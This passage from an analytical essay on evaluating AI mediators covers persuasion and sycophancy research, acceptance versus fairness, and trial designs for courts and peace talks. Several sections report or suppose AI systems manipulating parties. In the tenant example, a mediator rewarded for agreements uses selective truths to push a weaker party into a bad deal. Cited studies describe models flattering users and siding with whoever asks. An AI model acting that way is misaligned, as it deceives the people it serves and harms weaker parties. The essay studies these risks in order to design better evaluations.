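| Habermas Machine, described by Tessler and colleagues | Small groups discussing public issues | Nothing that the statement could change | Endorsement and shifts in opinion |
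| Konya and colleagues | Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders | Lives and homes in a real war, but no power to settle it | Endorsement in each group |
| Hale and Gratch | People playing a seller, with an AI buyer | A bonus of up to $3 | Impasse, emotion and joint gains |
| Bergen and Kraus | Students preparing for mediation | Little | Trust in the mediator |
| ProMediate | Simulated negotiators | Nothing | Convergence and the quality of interventions |
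| AgentMediation | Simulated disputants | Nothing | How the mediation unfolds and ends |

None of these studies checked whether the parties kept a settlement. Most produced no settlement, because they ended with advice, a statement or a simulated outcome. The sellers who reached a deal had no refund to pay or review to take down after the experiment. The Maryland study of human mediators, by contrast, checked for a year whether the parties had returned to court.

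## Should the parties' acceptance be the test?

The simplest way to judge an AI mediator is to count how often the parties accept its proposals. A defender of this test could argue as follows:

1. No single standard of fairness binds parties who disagree about what is fair.
2. A mediated settlement takes effect only if the parties consent.
3. Anyone can observe whether they have accepted.
4. Evaluators should therefore judge a mediator by whether the parties accept.

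The first three statements are largely right, but they support a weaker conclusion than the fourth. They show that a mediator can't succeed unless people accept some of its proposals, but not that universal acceptance would make it a success.

### Disagreement about fairness

Under four reasonable principles, Ruth's share of the money in the business ranged from $30,000 to $90,000, and she and Daniel had no way to calculate which principle to use. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) describes public questions such as climate policy and migration as similarly having no objectively correct answer. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that even the will of a group is indeterminate, because it does not exist independently of the procedure used to find it. An evaluator who marks a mediator down for missing "the" fair outcome may only be taking one party's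 side.

Still, people who disagree about the best outcome can agree that some outcomes are bad. Ruth and Daniel would both reject a plan that spent half the money on lawyers. Some disagreement about fairness is also self-serving, as the simulated lawsuit showed.

Acceptance isn't a neutral standard either, because it favours the party with the better fallback, in this case Ruth. Giving more to the party with the better fallback is itself a principle of division, and Daniel has no more reason to accept it than Ruth has to accept an equal split.

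Revel and Pénigaud compare AI summaries of collective opinion to compasses, which can help a group find its way, and warn against using them to make binding decisions. They do not conclude that whatever a group endorses should bind it.

### Consent and the people who give it

The second premise is the hardest to dispute, because a mediator cannot impose a settlement. But it shows only that a settlement requires the parties' consent, not that their consent measures the quality of the mediator's work. Surgeons also need consent to operate, but they aren't evaluated by how many patients agree to surgery.

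The premise also covers only the parties whose consent the settlement needs. Suppose the business owes a former bookkeeper $15,000 in wages. Ruth and Daniel could split the whole $120,000 and leave her unpaid. Both would accept, and the mediation would count as a success. Tessler and colleagues raise this problem in their own field, where a deliberation may affect far more people than take part in it. They say designers should consider the harm to people who don't take part.

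In a war, a settlement that the parties accept can do much more harm to other people. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Can AI bring peace to the Middle East?* (2024) describes Akord.ai, a chatbot that a non-governmental organisation trained on 1,500 documents about Sudan, especially past peace agreements. Its advice reflects the organisation's preference for "political accommodation", meaning compromise and power-sharing. Jonas Horner, who has worked on Sudanese peace talks, told the Bureau that armed groups "fighting their way to the table" for a share of power helped cause the present war. Each group may happily accept such a share, even though the deal encourages the next group to fight for one and civilians suffer as a result.

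### How far AI can move people

Acceptance is easier to observe than most alternatives, because a signature has a date and can be recorded without a scoring guide. But a signature does not show why the party signed, and AI systems have become very good at changing people's minds.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for British policy proposals in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

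Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

One large field experiment is weaker counterevidence than it first appears. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to versions of a chatbot, one of which argued against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, that version had moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion had so little effect partly because the chatbot never mentioned the policy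 to 40 percent of the users assigned to it.

Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a persuasive conversation. This reasoning does not apply to mediation, where the parties have come to discuss the dispute. A smaller experiment in the same project is closer to mediation, because the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. It presented a favourable view of social media to some participants and a balanced view to others. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

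None of these people was giving up land or money, and someone with a sacred value may be much harder to persuade. Persuasion can also help resolve a dispute. If B believes its chance of winning is 0.6 when it is really 0.3, a mediator who corrects the mistake may make a settlement possible. But an evaluator cannot assume that persuasive systems persuade by correcting mistakes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and checked the models' factual claims. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

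### True statements and a bad deal

A mediator can also mislead a party without saying anything false. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested seemingly neutral chatbots that framed public spending in terms of a value such as fiscal conservatism. It concludes that this framing can shift people's budget choices without explicit misinformation.

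The effect on a settlement could be large. Suppose a tenant without a lawyer wants her $2,000 deposit back. She has an 80 percent chance of winning it in court, where she would spend $100, so going to court is worth $1,500 to her. The landlord, who has a lawyer, offers $600. The mediator tells her, truthfully, that tenants sometimes lose and that cases can take months, but leaves out that tenants with evidence like hers usually win. She now puts her chance at 30 percent, which makes going to court seem worth only $500, and accepts the $600. Both parties have agreed to a deal that leaves her with $900 less than she could have expected from going to court.

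A mediator that is rewarded for agreements has a reason to do this. It can get an agreement by persuading either side to concede, and the tenant, who knows less about her case, is probably easier to persuade than the landlord's lawyer. This is more worrying because Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew relatively little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). They measured opinions on public policy, though, so applying their finding to concessions in a dispute is an inference.

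Parties may be able to protect themselves somewhat against AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested giving people a short warning before they talked to a persuasive chatbot. A similar warning would be easy to add to a mediation, but it might also make the parties distrust accurate advice.

### Flattery

Language models also tend to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 percent of them.

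In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. Those who used the flattering chatbot were more convinced they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its answers about 9 percent higher.

This objection applies more to satisfaction surveys than to acceptance. If a mediator convinces Ruth that she has been right all along, she may like the mediator more but be less willing to settle, and that problem would show up in a count of settlements. But a mediator that meets each side privately could also flatter both Ruth and Daniel into signing, by telling each that the deal vindicates them.

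Models already do something similar. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes "moral sycophancy", in which a model sides with whichever party to a conflict is asking. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared the judgements seven models gave directly to a user with their independent evaluations of the same conduct. The answers to users were systematically more agreeable or non-committal.

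Even if evaluators stop rewarding agreement, the flattery may remain. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked it through the training of SmolLM3, a small open model. On general requests for advice, the share of replies that validated the user rose from 19 to 81 percent when the developers trained the model on example conversations, then fell to 76 percent when they trained it on preferences between answers. This evidence comes from only one small model, but approval ratings are evidently not the only source of flattery.

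Asking the parties afterwards how the conversation went would reveal little about what changed their minds. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people took part in an experiment on attitudes to feminism, and most of them spoke with GPT-4o, an older model, for up to 12 minutes. GPT-4o shifted opinions towards feminism even when the researchers had given it no position to defend. It also flattered nearly everyone, which affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with whether they changed their minds.

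### When the right answer is no

B was right to refuse an equal split that required it to disarm first, and a mediator who talked B into signing would have seriously harmed it. The tenant should also have refused the $600. A test that counts every refusal as a failure would penalise a mediator for helping a party recognise a bad deal.

Parties may also accept bad terms because they are worn out. Project Didi, an Israeli start-up, uses machine learning on news reports to look for "ripe" moments, when the parties may be ready to negotiate. Critics told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that such moments tend to come when local people are exhausted, and that the resulting deals leave the causes of violence in place. As of the Bureau's December 2024 report, the project was not yet using its Palestinian model, partly because it had less Palestinian news to work with. A mediator relying on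 the project would therefore have known more about when Israelis might accept a deal than about when Palestinians might.

Some philosophers and political theorists object to agreement as the aim of deliberation. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate but doubts whether a machine that generates consensus produces the right kind of agreement. He also questions how morally inclusive such a system is and what idea of rationality is built into it. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, takes Volpe's main concern to be that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in reasoning together. On this view, participants must be able to challenge how a system represents them, and voting on the final wording is not enough.

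In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández makes a similar criticism of the design of the Habermas Machine. Its users work alone, so they never have to answer each other's arguments. The procedure also cannot end with users discovering that their positions are irreconcilable. According to Palomo Hernández, the philosopher Habermas thinks that honest argument requires being open to agreement, but that an argument can be worthwhile even if no agreement follows. Habermas himself said that the researchers had misunderstood his theory, according to *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), a blog post about a German newspaper article.

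Tessler and colleagues partly answer this by saying that a system like theirs could set out what a group agrees on and where it still differs, and that it should never manipulate people into agreement. But they are describing what a future version might do. In their experiments, every discussion ended with a winning statement.

Some measures of deliberation don't reward agreement. Flechtner uses one called the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between these two correlations. If two people's ratings and rankings both correlate at −0.7, they disagree strongly but score a perfect 1, because their policy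 rankings differ as much as their reasons do. If their ratings correlate at only 0.1 but their rankings at 0.9, they largely agree on policies but score −0.6.

A high score would do little for people under bombardment, who need the fighting to stop whether or not the two sides' reasons match their choices. The case against consensus is therefore strongest for public debate, where disagreement can safely continue, and weaker for disputes where it kills people. Even in such disputes, a party may be better off refusing a particular deal.

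### What mediators, experts and peace researchers would measure

The professional rules for human mediators do not treat settlements as proof of a mediator's worth. The main American code is the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), issued by the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution. It bases mediation on self-determination, defined as a voluntary, uncoerced decision in which each party makes free and informed choices. Parties may withdraw at any stage. Meyerson's comparison with the 1994 version shows that the earlier text referred to an uncoerced "agreement". The newer wording makes it clearer that a decision to leave without a deal is also an exercise of self-determination.

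Several of the code's rules would apply awkwardly to an AI system that developers had trained to produce settlements:

- A mediator must not undermine self-determination for the sake of a higher settlement rate.
- A mediator should not accept a fee that depends on the result.
- A mediator must not knowingly misrepresent a material fact.
- If a party has difficulty understanding the options, the mediator should look for ways to help them take part and decide for themselves.

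Rewarding an AI mediator for each agreement during training is much like paying a mediator a fee that depends on the result. The tenant's mediator would also have broken the first rule, even though everything it told her was true.

The weakness of this approach is that free and informed choice is difficult to verify, and the code acknowledges that a mediator cannot personally ensure it. A flawless process may also produce no settlement, which matters a great deal if a war continues. The code does not have the force of law by itself, and it was not written for machines.

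One argument for using expert judgement instead, as IFIT does when it scores chatbots' advice, is that parties do not know what they have overlooked. For example, a priest approaching a drug cartel may be pleased with advice that would get him killed. But experts do not have to live with the settlement, and they too may favour plans that seem sound but fail politically.

Researchers who study peace agreements would judge a settlement by whether the peace lasts. This test comes closest to what people want from a settlement, and it exposes terms that a party signed only under pressure. But the result takes years and depends on many things besides the mediator, such as whether a guarantor sends troops. A peace can also last because one side is too frightened to resist.

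Evaluators can use these measures alongside acceptance. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), which introduced the AgentMediation simulator, records whether simulated disputants accept the outcome and separately rates their satisfaction, the degree of consensus and the risk that the case will go to court. The same measures would make sense for human disputants.

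### A floor that consent cannot lower

Some rules in the mediators' code apply even if everyone would rather ignore them. Parties can usually agree to keep a mediator who has disclosed a conflict of interest. But if the conflict might reasonably be seen as undermining the integrity of the mediation, the mediator must withdraw even if the parties object. A company that sells an AI mediator to landlords and depends on them for its income could face this problem in every case it handles.

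That rule limits who may mediate. A floor of rights would also limit the terms, by ruling out some settlements even if every party accepts them. The clearest justification is that people can give up only their own claims. Ruth may take less money than she could win in court, but she and Daniel cannot waive the bookkeeper's wages. Similarly, two armies cannot agree to expel the inhabitants of a valley. In 1999 the UN's envoy signed Sierra Leone's peace agreement with a written reservation that its amnesty did not cover genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The parties accepted the amnesty, but many of the victims had no say in it.

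A floor that is too high can lead to more deaths by prolonging a war. In Colombia, the FARC might have gone on fighting if the mediators had insisted on prison sentences. Someone also has to decide what belongs in the floor, which brings back the disagreement about fairness described in the first premise. People who cannot agree on a fair division of land may still agree that nobody should be deported from it, so a short list of requirements has a better chance of wide support than a complete theory of justice.

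### Three plans

Suppose a mediator in a civil war can propose one of three plans. The numbers are invented, and each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded.

| Plan | Leaders accept | Ratification succeeds | Peace survives five years | All three happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest terms | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.11 |
| Middling terms | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Pushed through under pressure | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

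A mediator judged on fairness would choose the first plan, and one judged on acceptance would choose the third. The middle plan is about twice as likely as either to bring five years of peace. The fairest plan would become more likely to do so only if the leaders' chance of accepting it rose above 37.5%.

The last column counts all failures equally, although a collapse after one side has disarmed may be worse than no agreement. The chance that a plan comes into force and then collapses is about 5 percent for the fairest terms, 21 percent for the middling ones and 54 percent for those pushed through. If a collapse does as much harm as five years of peace does good, subtracting these chances from the figures in the last column gives 0.06 for the fairest plan, 0 for the middling one and −0.44 for the one pushed through. The fairest plan scores higher than the middling one once a collapse does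 about 60 percent as much harm as five years of peace does good.

A refusal need not end the talks. If the mediator proposes the fairest plan first, and the middling one only if the leaders refuse, the chance of five years of peace is 0.11 + 0.8 × 0.21, or about 0.28. That is higher than for any single plan, provided the refusal does not damage the talks and the delay does little harm. If the middling plan would expel a minority from its homes, a floor of rights would exclude it whatever its score.

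Evaluators would need evidence for every column to make this comparison for a real AI mediator, but the experiments so far address only the first column.

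## How to evaluate an AI mediator

The mediation-specific evaluations that Atalan and colleagues call for would have to follow disputes until well after the parties sign to fill in the other columns. Courts and peace researchers already use some of the methods this would require.

### What to measure at each stage

| Stage | Already in use | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Settlement counts; surveys about fairness and pressure | A check that each party understands the deal and its alternatives |
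| Result for the weaker party | Survey answers broken down by group | An independent estimate of its gain or loss compared with having no deal |
| Ratification | Referendums, union votes, opinion surveys | A vote or survey on each text an AI mediator drafts for a group |
| Six and twelve months later | Follow-up of court cases with human mediators | The same follow-up for AI mediation, counting every dispute that began |
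| Harm to people not present | No routine measure | An independent review of each settlement |

Some courts already ask about pressure as well as fairness. Maricopa County Superior Court in Arizona surveyed people who attended settlement conferences in the 2026 fiscal year. Ninety-eight percent of responses described the temporary judge as fair and impartial, but only 88 percent reported no pressure from the judge to settle, so some people apparently felt pressured by a judge they considered fair.

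Averages can hide the weaker party's experience. When the Resolution Systems Institute surveyed people after landlord-tenant mediation, every group's average rating was above 4 out of 5, but tenants were less likely than landlords and lawyers to rate the process highly. Of the 117 responses, 49 came from landlords' lawyers and only three from tenants' lawyers.

Even separate ratings can miss a loss that a party has not noticed. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees had AI agents trade their belongings for them. In two of the four parallel markets, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker of two Claude models. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. But people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair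 to both sides. Each agent represented one person rather than mediating between two, but a party to a mediation could overlook a loss in the same way.

Evaluators therefore need an outside estimate of what each party could have expected without a deal. The tenant who accepted $600 for her deposit lost $900 compared with going to court. The landlord, who could have expected to pay $1,600 after a trial, gained $1,000, not counting any legal fees he saved. Their average gain is $50, which makes a bad deal for the tenant look like a small success for both. Having an independent lawyer check the deal before she signed could have caught the problem, because the lawyer would have rated her chance of winning far higher than she did. Evaluators should decide who counts as the weaker party, for example whoever has no lawyer, before the evaluation starts.

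Ratification matters only when negotiators act for a group. Evaluators could show the settlement text to a random sample of its members and ask whether they prefer it to no deal, an option the Cypriot survey left out. Labour disputes would allow a stricter test, because union members often vote on contracts that their negotiators have accepted.

A mediator's compliance rate, the share of its settlements that the parties keep, can be misleading. Suppose an AI mediator and a professional each handle 100 disputes. The AI's parties reach 60 settlements and keep 36, while the professional's reach 50 and keep 40. The AI has the higher settlement rate, but that rate includes settlements the parties didn't keep. The professional has the higher compliance rate (80% against 60%), but perhaps only because the AI also settled harder cases. Counting kept settlements per 100 disputes, 36 for the AI and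 40 for the professional, avoids both problems.

A reviewer who does not know which mediator handled a case could check for harm to people not present by listing everyone the settlement would leave worse off. In Ruth and Daniel's case, the list would include the unpaid bookkeeper. The parties would have to let the reviewer read a confidential document, and some would refuse.

### Tests of judgement

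Evaluators can test some of a mediator's judgement in an afternoon, using invented cases whose answers they know. For example, they can give the system two versions of a case that differ in one fact. In the basic version, A will accept no less than 0.6 of the territory, B will let A have up to 0.8, and both keep their weapons.

| Skill | Fact that changes | How a good response changes |
|---|---|---|
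| Finding out who can block the deal | B's voters must approve it, and would let A have at most 0.65 | It proposes between 0.6 and 0.65 for A instead of 0.7 |
| Knowing when to wait | B overrates its army and will let A have at most 0.5 | It stops proposing divisions and works on contacts and on B's mistaken estimate |
| Noticing a missing guarantee | B must disarm first, and nobody will protect it | It asks for a guarantor or for disarmament in stages before recommending that B sign |

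The evaluators would mention the vote only if the system asked who had to approve the deal. To pass, a system would have to get both versions right, so one that always advised waiting would fail.

These paired cases are a proposal, but some existing tests overlap with them. The scoring questions that Bussemaker and Freeman used touch on some of the same skills. IFIT has published their requests and all the replies, which lets others check the scoring but also lets developers train on the test, so new cases would have to stay private. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for legal mediation that covers 11 strategies and four patterns of behaviour by the parties. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which concerns agents that bargain for one user, points out that an agent could close every deal and still violate its duties to that user, such as staying within its authority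 and protecting private information.

### Scoring forecasts

A mediator also needs to judge how likely the parties are to accept a proposal. Evaluators can score these forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the parties accept and 0 if they don't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25, as *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) explains.

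Suppose two systems forecast whether both parties will accept each of five proposals.

| Proposal | Accepted? | Cautious system | Bold system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | No | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | No | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.6 | 1 |
| 5 | No | 0.6 | 1 |
| Brier score | | 0.132 | 0.200 |

The cautious system's squared errors are 0.04, 0.09, 0.01, 0.16 and 0.36, which average 0.132. Both systems predict the wrong outcome only on the fifth proposal, but the bold one scores worse because it was certain. A forecaster who knew only that parties accept 40 percent of such proposals and answered 0.4 every time would score 0.24. With one more mistake, the bold system would score 0.4.

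The Brier score also rewards honest forecasts, a property that *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls strict propriety. If a system estimates a 0.7 chance of acceptance and reports that estimate, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it instead reports that acceptance is certain, its expected score is 0.30, which is worse.

Real models sometimes behave like the bold system. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested forecasts of whether cancer trials would be completed. DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 percent for 85 percent of the trials and scored 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from always giving the overall completion rate. A statistical correction for its overconfidence improved its score to 0.148, so its answers contained useful information.

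*TERMS-Bench* (2026) already uses a Brier score to evaluate a negotiating agent's beliefs about whether its opponent is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Scoring a mediator's forecasts of acceptance would be new, and would need two safeguards. A model's training data may include the result of a past dispute such as the Colombian plebiscite, so evaluators should use disputes that are still undecided. A mediator could also make its own forecasts come true by persuading the parties, so the evaluators should choose the proposals, record the forecasts in advance and have somebody else present the terms.

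### Comparison groups

The right comparison depends on how people would use the system. A group with no mediator shows whether AI helps at all. Novice mediators are a fair comparison where the alternative is a volunteer with little training. Only a comparison with professionals can show whether AI could replace them. Hale and Gratch call for such a test before anyone uses AI mediators in high-stakes professional settings. For peace talks, the most important group to test is professionals with an AI adviser.

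Professionals may ignore their AI adviser. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) dealt with a similar problem in a bargaining game by giving players access to AI help and letting them decide at each step whether to use it. If evaluators assign access at random and count everyone who received it, they measure what happens when an organisation buys the system, including when its staff don't use it. The bargaining experiment hid each player's use of AI from the others. Mediators should not hide their use of AI from real parties, so the results of a real trial would also include the effects of any distrust of AI.

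An evaluation should also count the parties who don't use the service. When a court in Collin County, Texas, offered a text-based online service for debts and small claims, RSI found that 73 percent of cases settled if both sides used it, similar to the rate where in-person mediation was available. But parties who both log in may already be more willing to settle than those who don't.

### How many disputes a trial needs

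Hale and Gratch's impasse rates were 54 percent without a mediator and 47 percent with an AI one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of that size, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs n disputes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.54 and p₂ = 0.47, this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0049, or about 800 disputes per group.

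The groups in the experiment were small, with between 50 and 59 in each. It had only about a 12 percent chance of detecting the seven-point fall in impasses, and could reliably have detected only a much larger one, from 54 percent to about 29 percent. By the usual margin of error, the result is compatible with AI mediation doing anything from reducing impasses by 25 percentage points to increasing them by 11. Bergen and Kraus had even fewer participants, with 20 students preparing with an AI and 18 with a human.

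Courts have enough cases to test AI mediators properly, but a trial would take time. *Scaling Court Diversion*, published by the American Arbitration Association, describes a consumer debt programme in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, that had 420 eligible cases in the first eight months of 2024. At that rate, comparing two groups of 800 would take one county two and a half years, even if everyone agreed to take part. Running all four comparison groups, with an AI-only group added, would take more than five years, so several courts would have to run the trial together. They would also need common rules for counting outcomes, because a withdrawn claim might be a success or merely a plaintiff giving up. In Lancaster County, the parties settled 128 cases and plaintiffs withdrew their claims in 68.

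### Whether simulated parties can stand in for people

Simulation makes large samples practical, because software can run thousands of disputes overnight. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) adapted 40 scenarios from real conflicts, ran them with and without a mediator, and measured how much of the disagreement left unresolved without a mediator was removed with one. For example, if the parties reach 0.4 by themselves and 0.6 with a mediator, on a scale where 1 is full consensus, the mediator has closed 0.2 of the missing 0.6, or a third. The best of the eight models tested closed about a third of the gap.

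Yun and colleagues kept only scenarios in which the simulated parties failed to reach agreement in three consecutive runs without a mediator. This avoids crediting the mediator for easy cases, but a dispute that would settle unaided one time in five has a 51 percent chance of failing all three runs. Anyone who selects cases this way therefore needs to compare the mediated runs with fresh runs without a mediator. The scenarios are also meant to be resolvable, so a mediator gets no credit for recognising when a dispute can't be resolved.

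The researchers checked that the simulated parties followed their assigned personalities, and that the consensus scores matched experts' judgements (a correlation of 0.82). They did not check whether real people would accept the same deals, and other studies give reasons to doubt that they would. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* used the jersey dispute with people or language models in both roles. People walked away 13 percent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did, while GPT-4.1 walked away in 22 percent of disputes and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 53 percent. These walk-away rates differed between models by far more than the seven points between AI mediation and no mediation.

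Language models also reproduce individual differences poorly. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) found that people high in neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotion, were less likely to accept an offer in the jersey dispute. None of three models given matching personality profiles showed that pattern.

These were older models, but better models may not solve the problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people using an AI customer-service agent. The simulated customers were too cooperative and showed too little frustration, which made the agent look more successful than it was with real people. Models with greater general ability were not reliably better at imitating customers. An angry party to a dispute is probably harder to imitate than someone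 changing a flight.

Giving a model more information about a person improves its predictions less than one might expect. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict their answers in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the predictions and the real answers was 0.20. The predictions had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only demographic facts and 0.629 for random answers.

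LLMs simulate groups better than individuals, and they do better with good starting information. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), the agents reproduced how cooperation develops in a group but not the variety of individual behaviour. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that models matched people's changes of mind only when researchers gave the models realistic initial views. A mediator might therefore learn something from simulating a public whose opinions pollsters have measured, but predicting whether a particular commander will sign is much harder.

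### AI delegates and Habermolt

An AI delegate differs from a simulation because a real person authorises it to act and can correct it. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where such delegates deliberate for their users. Each delegate interviews its user, keeps notes, and can then join discussions without asking. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks possible group statements, and a voting rule picks the winner. The site had 159 delegates and 2,404 opinions when the paper was written.

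The agents' opinions were more alike when the agents wrote from their notes (average similarity 0.745) than when they first interviewed the user about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who gave them may have been unusual, so the exact gap is uncertain. The pattern still suggests that some of what an agent presents as its user's view comes from the model.

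Users can correct anything their agent writes, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have read what their agent wrote. Their silence is weak evidence of consent, and in a peace process it would be dangerous to claim on that basis that a population supported a text.

Low and colleagues used two language models, rather than the users, to judge how well the group statements represented people. The two models' judgments could differ sharply. When one method of writing statements was compared with a standard alternative, one model rated its statements better in 26 percent of comparisons and the other in 87 percent. Asking the users how well the statements represented them would be a more straightforward check.

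That check has to include more than whether people like their agents. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, had 12 people help design agents to represent their views on household energy. Most came to feel well represented, but their agents' answers to new questions matched their own only some of the time. Fell argues that helping to build an agent can make people trust it too much.

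### What simulations leave out

Most simulated disputes end when the parties agree. Nobody has to win a referendum or persuade fighters to disarm, and no new president wants to cancel the deal. The simulated parties lose nothing if they sign bad terms. Researchers can add a vote or a later chance to cheat, but then they also have to assume how voters and cheaters behave.

Tests of AI mediators only partly reproduce the private information in real negotiations. Yun and colleagues hide each party's priorities from the mediator, which makes their test harder than Hale and Gratch's. But a developer wrote those priorities down, whereas a real government may not know its own limit until it faces an offer, and may keep secrets from its own negotiators.

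Simulation is still useful for finding faults. If an AI mediator reveals one side's confidential limit to the other in a simulated dispute, developers should fix that before anyone relies on the mediator. The paired cases also work well in simulation, because the evaluators set the parties' limits and so know whether a deal is possible.

### An order of trials

No standard sequence exists for testing AI mediators. A cautious one would move to higher stakes only after a system had done well at lower ones:

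1. Simulated disputes, to find leaks, false statements and failures on the paired cases.
2. Role-play with people, who can refuse deals but have little to lose.
3. Consumer and small-claims disputes, with random assignment and follow-up for a year.
4. Labour and community disputes, where negotiators need other people's approval.
5. Peace talks, where the AI first makes sealed forecasts that nobody in the talks sees, and later advises the human mediator.

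AI mediators are starto move from role-play to real disputes. Mediation Magazine reports that Dyspute.ai, which sells an AI mediation platform, is running pilots with mediation providers. The company hopes to sell to small claims courts later but accepts that courts are "not going to be the guinea pigs". Pilots without a randomly assigned comparison group can measure satisfaction and settlement rates, but they cannot show whether the platform works as well as a human mediator.

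At every step that involves people, the parties should know that the mediator is an AI, and they should know who built it and what it records. They also need a real alternative. A tenant who can have an AI mediator today or a human one in six months may accept the AI because her rent is due. Trials could reduce that pressure by making both available equally soon and letting parties switch to a human at any point.

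Confidentiality gets harder to protect as the stakes rise. In peace talks, the mediation team should control the computers that hold its notes, and each party should decide whether the system may use what it has said in private. If a party refuses, the system can still make forecasts from public information. Evaluators could score sealed forecasts without letting an untested system influence the talks, though a leaked forecast that one side was about to concede could do serious damage. They could publish the scores years later without the underlying text.

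### Too few wars

One objection is that the last step can never produce statistics like those from the earlier steps. Suppose an AI adviser reduced the share of agreements that fail within five years from 40 to 30 percent. By the same formula, detecting this would take about 350 signed agreements with the adviser and 350 without. PA-X lists enough agreements, but many come from the same peace process, so they are hardly independent. Nobody could assign wars to the two groups at random, and developers would have replaced the adviser long before the five years were up.

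The objection is right about outcome statistics for wars. Small-claims results can't replace them, because success with a $2,000 deposit is weak evidence that a system can recognise a commitment problem between armies. Failures in small claims are stronger evidence of how a system would perform in a war, so one that talks tenants out of good cases should not advise anyone on a ceasefire.

Forecasts help somewhat because one set of talks can produce dozens of them. The system might predict whether a delegation will accept a clause, whether its fighters will observe a local truce, or whether a parliament will vote for the text. These events are related, so fifty forecasts from one war provide much less information than fifty from different wars.

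Case review can examine the advice itself, using a complete record of the information the system had, what it recommended and what the mediator did with the recommendation. The review should include cases where the mediator rejected the advice. To limit hindsight bias, reviewers should judge the advice before learning how the talks ended. Many will already know the war, and changing names in the file will not help much, so some should write their assessments while the talks are still going on.

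Reviewers would still not know what would have happened without the system. But they could discover that it had recommended disarming one side when nobody would protect that side, and a mediator could act on that finding without evidence from 350 agreements.
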